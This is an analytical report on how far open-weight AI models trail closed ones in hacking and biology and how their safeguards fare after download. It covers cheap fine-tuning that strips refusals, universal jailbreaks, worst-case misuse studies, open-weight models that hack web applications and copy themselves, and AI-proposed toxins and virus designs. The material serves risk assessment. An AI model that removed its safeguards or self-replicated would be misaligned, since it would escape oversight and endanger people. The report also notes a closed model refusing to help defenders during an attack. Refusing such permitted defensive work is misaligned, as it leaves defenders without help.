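An attacker can also try again. If each run has a one in ten chance of succeeding, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of at least one success. A less reliable model may therefore be good enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, so measuring the lag by average progress overstates the protection it provides. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might notice the first few failures and fix the weakness.

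The tests may also be slightly unfair to open-weight models. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a skilled user could fine-tune a model for hacking. CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal may therefore get less out of a closed model than its test score suggests, so its practical advantage over an open-weight model could be smaller than the lag implies.

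### Biology

Comparable estimates for biological weapons are hard to find. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. This is the closest estimate to a measured lag, but "a few months" is too vague to show whether the lag in biology differs from the lag in hacking.

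CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it recorded only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so a detailed but wrong protocol would have counted as compliance. On a separate set of science olympiad problems that included biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. The gap is small, but solving exam problems is very different from helping a novice in a laboratory.

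How far downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking is not a reliable guide to how far they trail in biology. Developers train their models heavily on programming, where software can check the answers, and hacking draws on much the same skills. Laboratory advice is harder to check, so the lag in biology could be longer. It could also be shorter if the useful knowledge is already in published papers that every developer trains on.

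### Who makes the downloadable models

A free model can come from a large developer. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, and it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. By mid-July investors valued it at about $65 billion, according to CAISI, which makes it far larger than T2 Laboratories was. It is still tiny beside Anthropic, which spent roughly ninety times Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

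Moonshot is also a Beijing start-up, with Alibaba among its investors. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a version with further post-training and about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up about 3 terabytes, over seven times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Running it therefore takes several eight-chip servers, whereas Llama could fit on one. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer. The leading American open-weight model in December 2026, Ergo, came from Amazon, one of the largest companies in the world.

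Epoch AI's estimates of training compute give an idea of the resources involved. The last column uses the same chip prices as the earlier estimates and covers only the final training run.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | about $11 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | about $12 million |
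| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about $15 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | about $25 million |
| GPT-5 (closed) | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about $170 million |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored less than 2 points below it on Epoch AI's index, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, but even if it is wrong by a factor of two, Moonshot got close with far less. A company can therefore stay within months of the frontier without frontier-scale resources. A small group still couldn't train a model like K2.5, and can benefit from one only because Moonshot pays for the training and then gives the model away.

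Chinese developers also have fewer chips to use. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies can close some of the gap by renting chips abroad, which the American rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict.

### If the releases stopped or the chips ran short

Losing chips would probably lengthen the lag but not end the releases. Moonshot forecasts that its major releases would then come a year or more apart, instead of six months. If each new model still came out 64 days behind the frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, and no other developer released a better one in between, the average lag would be 64 days plus half the time between releases. That is roughly five months with two releases a year and eight months with one. Releases from other developers would shorten the lag somewhat, but with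 fewer chips each model might also come out further behind.

A company may also decide to stop giving its models away. Meta, which released the Llama models for free, offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 for 12 days before releasing the parameters (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Once the parameters are public, other companies can run the model and undercut Moonshot's price. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) treats the future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

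If Chinese developers stopped releasing model weights today, K3.1 Pro would remain the best downloadable model for a while, and its lag behind the best closed models would grow every day. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out. If American open-weight models kept that distance, one would match K3.1 Pro around the end of February 2027, when the lag would be about six months, twice what it is now. If American developers stopped as well, the lag would keep growing. But nobody could recall K3.1 Pro or its predecessors, so even a complete halt would only prevent the spread of abilities that no open-weight model yet has.

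## How well do safeguards survive once a model can be downloaded?

Nobody can recall a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro once people have downloaded it, so any protection against misuse has to be built into the model. Most of a closed model's protection is outside the model, where its developer can screen questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and ban accounts. None of this works when people run a model on their own computers, because the developer never sees what they ask.

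The developer also can no longer repair a model once it has been downloaded. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A universal jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer many requests it should refuse. xAI and Google can patch the models on their own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, which an attacker has no reason to switch to.

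Some companies now offer filters that users can add to a model themselves. Mistral, a French developer, has released Shieldstral, a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A school that runs an open-weight model might well want it, but an attacker would leave it out.

The only safeguards left are those in the model's parameters. These are the refusals it learned in post-training and its inability to share knowledge it never acquired.

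### What it costs to remove a refusal

Anyone who has a model's parameters can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. According to earlier research cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), this is easy partly because fine-tuning typically leaves a model's underlying abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which further fine-tuning can remove. Protections added after pre-training have consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the parameters.

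Several hundred steps would cost a few dollars for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on models of that size, 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which comes to $50 to $100 at the rental prices used earlier. Larger models cost more. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Training GLM-4.7, an earlier model from the same company, took computing power worth about $11 million, some 9,000 times as much.

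Most people wouldn't have to pay even that. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that thousands of model versions without safeguards are already on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

Removing a model's refusals only gives access to abilities it already has. A model that is bad at finding flaws in browser code will still be bad at it without its refusals. Adding a missing ability takes suitable training data, people who know how to use it, and usually far more computing power than removing refusals does. The danger from a downloadable model therefore depends mainly on what it could do before anyone tampered with it and on how much an attacker could add through further training.

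### A model that seldom refused

Some open-weight models need little tampering to get past their safeguards. According to The Next Web, SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or harm, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

CAISI got a more mixed result when it ran the same model on its own servers. It wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But GLM-5.2 never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working exploit over as many as 300 turns. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

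The two sets of results probably differ because the testers framed their requests differently. GLM-5.2 often refuses when a user states a criminal purpose, but it will do the same technical work when the user doesn't mention one. An attacker can easily leave the purpose out. Refusing more broadly could also block legitimate work, because a security engineer testing a company's defences may need the same exploit.

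CAISI says its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it used only prompts and didn't test any version with the refusals removed. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, seems no better protected. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

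Before August 2025, developers usually judged the risk of an open release by how often the model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. When OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, its researchers instead tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes this work, assumes an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This attacker couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it much further.

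The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on graduate-level science questions. For biology, they then gave it specialist training and practice in searching the web. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions and held back the professional-level ones for the final test.

They compared the result with o3, a leading OpenAI model of the time, which OpenAI had judged to be below the danger level it calls High. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, so that safeguards wouldn't distort the comparison.

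The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the two models did about equally well on average. The modified model answered written questions very well, but it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3 on every hacking test where the two differed, and neither model could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded the modified model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking.

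The study also shows that the two kinds of tampering work differently. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, but after the training it scored above the experts' 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from web search. In hacking, the original model had never refused OpenAI's tests, so removing refusals could not raise its score. The extra training raised its score on the professional puzzles by an amount small enough to be chance, and none of the other methods the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

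A large budget and OpenAI's own training methods added almost no hacking skill. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such general skills. This is good but not conclusive evidence that adding an ability is hard. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and had fairly little training data, with no examples of real, undiscovered flaws, so a team with better data might have got further.

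Repeated attempts could also make up for some lack of skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts without being noticed, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

### What the result means for stronger models

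The result was reassuring only because gpt-oss lacked dangerous abilities. OpenAI had used its latest methods to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this training gave almost no protection against a capable attacker.

Downloadable models have since become much stronger. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, and Kimi K3 later completed the 32-step network attack once in ten runs. AISI's networks differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the choice of test is unlikely to explain the change from no completed attacks to one. An attacker who starts with a model like Kimi K3 already has the ability that Wallace and colleagues failed to add.

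Biology is less clear. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. If downloadable models trail in biology by the same three to eight months as in other areas, one of them had reached ChatGPT Agent's level by about March 2026. The best way to check whether one has would be to repeat OpenAI's study on a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

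### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material. OpenAI did this to a limited extent with gpt-oss, roughly halving the text from several biology datasets. This made no clear difference, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, tried to remove nearly all the dangerous biology from the training data. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Before training, software scanned every document for a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strict version of the filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of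 the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

The test for this effect used questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still did much worse than the unfiltered one. They resisted the fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections. One of those protections, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on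 ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company that adapted such a model for a harmless purpose could remove the safeguard without noticing. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

Filtering thus forces an attacker to add an ability rather than uncover one. The computing power is still cheap, since the 10,000 steps cost no more than about $100 and an attacker could run many more. Suitable data may be the greater obstacle. The documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, although the documents alone may have cost much less. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, because only an expert can recognise it. Nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

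Filtering protects much less if the model can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the filtered models a paper's abstract containing the answer to each, and the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. That is true of an expert, but a novice may need the model to understand the paper.

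The experiments also used small models that were weak even for their size, and tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are far from laboratory work. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it does know. Filtering probably also works less well for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas hacking skill draws on general programming, which developers want models to learn.

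### The case for releasing models anyway

People who favour open release don't generally deny that safeguards can be removed. They argue that openness has benefits closed models can't match, and that critics assess the risk wrongly.

An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and often pay less. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (*Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates*, 2026). Open models also help safety research. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could try to break them.

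Open models can also help defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an attacker in July 2026 after a commercial frontier model had refused to help. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) cites the case as evidence that closed models aren't inherently safer. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

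Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defenses that quickly. The Hugging Face case does show that a refusal can leave a defender without help in an emergency. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, since few of them have engineers who could set up a large open-weight model during an attack. The developer of a closed model could also give vetted defenders a version that refuses less, though the defenders would have to arrange access before they needed it.

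One argument for releasing a model is that it adds little risk, meaning it makes little harm possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K2, already scored at or near the level of the released version, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to limit attackers. OpenAI also deliberately made a dangerous version of gpt-oss, which generally scored higher than those other models. But OpenAI hadn't modified the other models in the same way, so this comparison understates what attackers could already have done with them.

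This reasoning is sound for a single release but can fail over many. Suppose a rule permits any model that raises the best open-weight score on a test of dangerous ability by no more than 5 points. Ten releases in a row that each add 4 points would all pass, and together they would raise the score by 40. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

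The added risk also depends on what attackers could otherwise obtain. In 2025, o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in OpenAI's hacking tests, so a paying customer could get much the same help from a closed model as from a downloaded one. A year later, Opus 4.7 refused SaferAI's hacking tasks almost every time. When closed models refuse that reliably, an equally capable open-weight model gives attackers help they would otherwise lack. Jailbreaks reduce this difference, but unlike a downloaded model, they can suddenly stop working.

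*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release between releasing everything and releasing nothing, with a model's openness depending on a rigorous risk assessment and on the safety its developer has demonstrated. For the strongest models, this would presumably require a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, which a small developer may not have the budget and expertise to run. Z.ai is not especially small, but it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

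## Can a small or specialised model be dangerous on its own?

The strongest downloadable models take several servers to run, so most people can't use them on their own machines. A model with a few billion parameters runs on a good laptop, and a model built for a single scientific task can also be cheap to train. If such a model were enough to cause a catastrophe, supervising the largest developers would do little to prevent it. Researchers have tested this possibility most directly for hacking, as part of a debate that began with one of the strongest models of 2026.

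### What Claude Mythos Preview did

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before similar models became common.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker might use, for example to take control of a computer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The thousand runs that produced this and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

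The showcase result concerned a 17-year-old bug in another operating system, FreeBSD. One of its network services copied up to 400 bytes of each incoming message into a space with room for 96. The extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chose them carefully could take over the server. Mythos Preview found the bug after several hours of scanning and wrote a working exploit, with no human help after the first request. The exploit was too long for a single message, so the model split it across several.

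Earlier models could find vulnerabilities but rarely exploited them. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of its ten runs.

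Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically for hacking. They think its hacking skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, it is the kind of skill that should appear first in the strongest general models, according to the concentration view.

### Could cheap models have found the same flaws?

Within two days, AISLE, a start-up that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, disputed that this work needs such a model. AISLE's founder, Fort, writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company gave eight inexpensive models the faulty FreeBSD function and asked for a security assessment. All eight spotted the mistake in a single answer, without tools. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort concluded that the system around a model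 matters more than the model.

Several objections apply, some of which Fort had listed. AISLE picked out the function in advance, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files. The prompts also contained hints. For the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE told the models to consider what happens when a counter passes its maximum and wraps round, which is central to the flaw. Even with this hint, only gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole flaw, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

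A reader, Chase Brower, then gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE repeated the check with six models, three times each, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. A model that flags nearly all code will almost always flag the code with the real flaw, so finding that flaw is weak evidence of skill. If a model wrongly flagged even 1% of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, someone would have to check 350 false reports.

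Describing an exploit is also easier than building one. When AISLE pointed out that the full attack wouldn't fit in one message, none of the models produced Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the attack across several messages. Some produced other workarounds, but AISLE didn't test them.

AISLE's next experiment addressed the first objection. Fort's *System Over Model* introduces a simple scanner that goes through every file of a program. A cheap model first writes a short security briefing on the file, then looks for flaws using examples of common mistakes. It then reviews each suspected flaw over several more rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence. The table shows how three downloadable models did on the FreeBSD flaw, first with only the function and then with the scanner and the whole 1,653-line file. Each model ran each test three times.

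| Model | Parameters used per token | Function only: found flaw | Function only: no false alarm after repair | Whole file with scanner: found flaw | Whole file with scanner: no false alarm after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

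With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b stopped raising false alarms about this flaw, though it missed the real flaw once. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that repeated checks can filter out many of a weak model's mistakes.

Semgrep, a company that sells code scanning, got much worse results without such a scaffold. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models by giving them whole files and little more than an instruction to find the vulnerability. In eight attempts each, none gave a fully correct account of either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw, although the five included Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When Semgrep supplied only the faulty FreeBSD function, both of those models identified the problem every time. The two companies' results are compatible if AISLE's briefings, examples and repeated checks account for much of the difference.

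AISLE then ran its scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines, in ten hours. The scanner used GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest and cheapest of OpenAI's closed models at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising, with help from coding assistants, and found several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed some of them. The fees for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD, and the tests on known flaws came to less than $100.

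This is good evidence that a small group can find new flaws with cheap models. But the final review took skill, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE also sells a system, so it has a commercial interest in showing that systems matter more than models, while Anthropic has the opposite interest.

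### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compared the public evidence in June. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) on about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding vulnerabilities. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. Vidoc Security, another vendor, reported progress on several of the showcase findings with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, though neither is a small model. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer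 program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI thinks Claude Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms confirmed 1,726 of the 1,900 suspected flaws they reviewed (91%), but another 21,119 were still awaiting outside review in May. With reviewers this scarce, defenders benefit a lot from fewer false alarms. Small models' false alarms probably hinder attackers less, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can privately discard a hundred bad leads.

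### What a scaffold can supply

A scaffold can choose which code to examine, prompt a model with useful techniques, keep notes, try several approaches at once and test the results. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with exploits. Its scaffold solved 39 of 40 security competition tasks using GLM-5.2, compared with 35 for an ordinary coding agent and 33 for a simpler one using the same model.

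They also tested their scaffold on *ExploitGym* (2026), a harder benchmark based on 898 real vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 solved 79 tasks with their scaffold and 39 with a standard one. The true gain could be larger, because they tried the new scaffold on only 225 of the tasks. The newer GLM-5.3 improved from 130 to 157 with the new scaffold, matching Mythos Preview's result from the spring, though GLM-5.3 had eight hours per task instead of two. Neither GLM model is small, so these results show that a scaffold can help a large but somewhat weaker model catch up.

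Small models have more trouble turning what they know into something that works. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested Qwen models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Each model received a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and had to write an input that made the program crash. The smallest model succeeded in 14 of 30 runs, all on the six easier tasks. It failed all 12 runs on the four harder tasks, where a compressed version of the newest 27-billion-parameter model succeeded 8 times and a model of the same size from two generations earlier succeeded only once.

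In almost every run that García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model named the right function. In one failed run, a model submitted 243 different files that all began with the same wrong byte, so the program rejected each one before reaching the flaw. A scaffold that checked the file format could have caught this. But the tests were fairly undemanding. Two of the easier tasks accepted an empty file, and crashing a program is much less than taking control of it.

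Specialised training can also make up for a model's small size in a narrow job. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from Cisco that searches a program for the files containing a given type of weakness. On 500 such tasks, it came close to GPT-5.5 and beat GLM-5.2, which is over 200 times larger, and it cost less than $0.002 per task. But even the best models did this job badly, and Cisco's scored only 0.223 on a scale where 1 means finding every faulty file without a false alarm.

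Sometimes the choice of scaffold matters more than the choice of model. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many examples of a common web flaw with the best of three scaffolds as with the worst. Mythos found only 20 of 144 examples, slightly fewer than GLM-5.2. Semgrep sells a competing scaffold and could test Mythos only inside one of Anthropic's products, so its comparison of scaffolds is more informative than its result for Mythos.

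The larger model's advantage was clearest against well-protected software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview took full control of that part using 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the same scaffold, though one did so using two of the flaws with a private scaffold. Kimi K3, which is far larger than any model that runs on a laptop, still couldn't do it in the government tests of July.

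METR's list of catastrophic capabilities also includes self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes open-weight models that broke into web applications and then copied themselves. It cites earlier work in which a 32-billion-parameter model replicated itself 70% of the time. For the 2026 study, the researchers built the applications themselves, with one simple flaw in each. Few servers on the internet have both an exploitable flaw and a chip that can run such a model. A model that can copy itself in a laboratory might therefore not spread far outside it.

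These results suggest that small models are most dangerous when used by skilled people, who can build the scaffold, recognise a promising lead and supply the last creative step. A novice who relies on the model to do everything still seems to need a much larger one, at least for well-defended targets.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

A model that designs molecules doesn't have to write code or hold a conversation, so it can be far smaller than a general-purpose model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses one called MegaSyn to look for new medicines. The software normally penalises molecules likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of new technology, the company's researchers rewarded toxicity instead. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that the model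 proposed about 40,000 molecules above their chosen threshold in under six hours, on the company's own server. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than known agents.

The experiment fits the comparison with chemistry well, because a small firm with ordinary hardware got this result from a tool it already had. But it didn't show that anyone could make a weapon this way. The researchers made none of the molecules and didn't check whether they could be made. The toxicity figures were predictions, which may be unreliable for compounds unlike those the software was trained on. Known nerve agents are also deadly enough that people able to manufacture and spread one would gain little from a longer list. Inspectors who look only for known compounds could still miss new ones.

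### Models that write DNA

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, and its partners released Evo 2, which predicts the next letter of DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters. By the 6ND rule, training it took 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $5.6 million in rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 30 times as much compute. Other design models are even smaller than Evo 2. ProteinMPNN, which many laboratories use to design proteins, has fewer than two million parameters.

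Evo 2 can help predict whether a change in a human gene is harmful. It can also write sequences as long as the genome of a simple bacterium, but a sequence that looks natural may not work in a living cell. The strongest demonstration so far that generated sequences can work came in September 2025, when King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

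These viruses can't infect people. Their genomes are among the smallest known, and the researchers started from one that biologists had studied for decades. Specialists adapted the models to this family of viruses, selected the designs and tested them in a well-equipped laboratory. The experiment shows that a model costing a few million dollars can help experts create a working virus. It provides much less evidence about the larger and more complicated viruses that cause human disease, or about what people without that expertise could do.

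Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. In late 2025 Black and colleagues showed that fine-tuning restores some of the model's ability to predict these viruses' sequences. The exclusion gives only partial protection once people have the model's parameters, as is true of refusals in language models. But predicting the sequences somewhat better falls far short of designing a working virus.

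### From a design to a weapon

A file that describes a molecule or a virus harms nobody by itself. Someone has to obtain the ingredients, and governments control trade in many chemicals usable in weapons. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers' orders. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, points out that even someone with an AI-generated design for a virus needs a laboratory to make it, and suggests stronger safeguards around materials and sensitive data.

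The laboratory work takes skills that people learn mostly by practice, and written instructions rarely cover everything that can go wrong. The product also needs testing, because designs often fail. Nearly 95% did in King and colleagues' experiment. Making a large amount of a poison and spreading it effectively are also hard. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

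Unlike a chemical, a contagious virus can spread on its own, so an attacker would need to produce far less of it. Laboratory skill may then be the main remaining barrier, which makes it important to know how much AI helps people who lack it.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Roughly half could use the internet and the leading chatbots of the time, and the rest could use only the internet.

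Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but that difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

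The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 didn't turn novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It can't rule out useful help, because so few people in either group finished. The interval reaches 2.62, so the results are also compatible with chatbots more than doubling the chance of success on a task. A real attacker might have months instead of weeks, or some prior training.

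*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found a much larger effect on work at a computer. On eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The contrast with the trial suggests that AI has made the knowledge much easier to obtain but the manual work only a little easier. Both studies are old by the standards of the field, and newer models may be better at diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment, for instance from a photograph.

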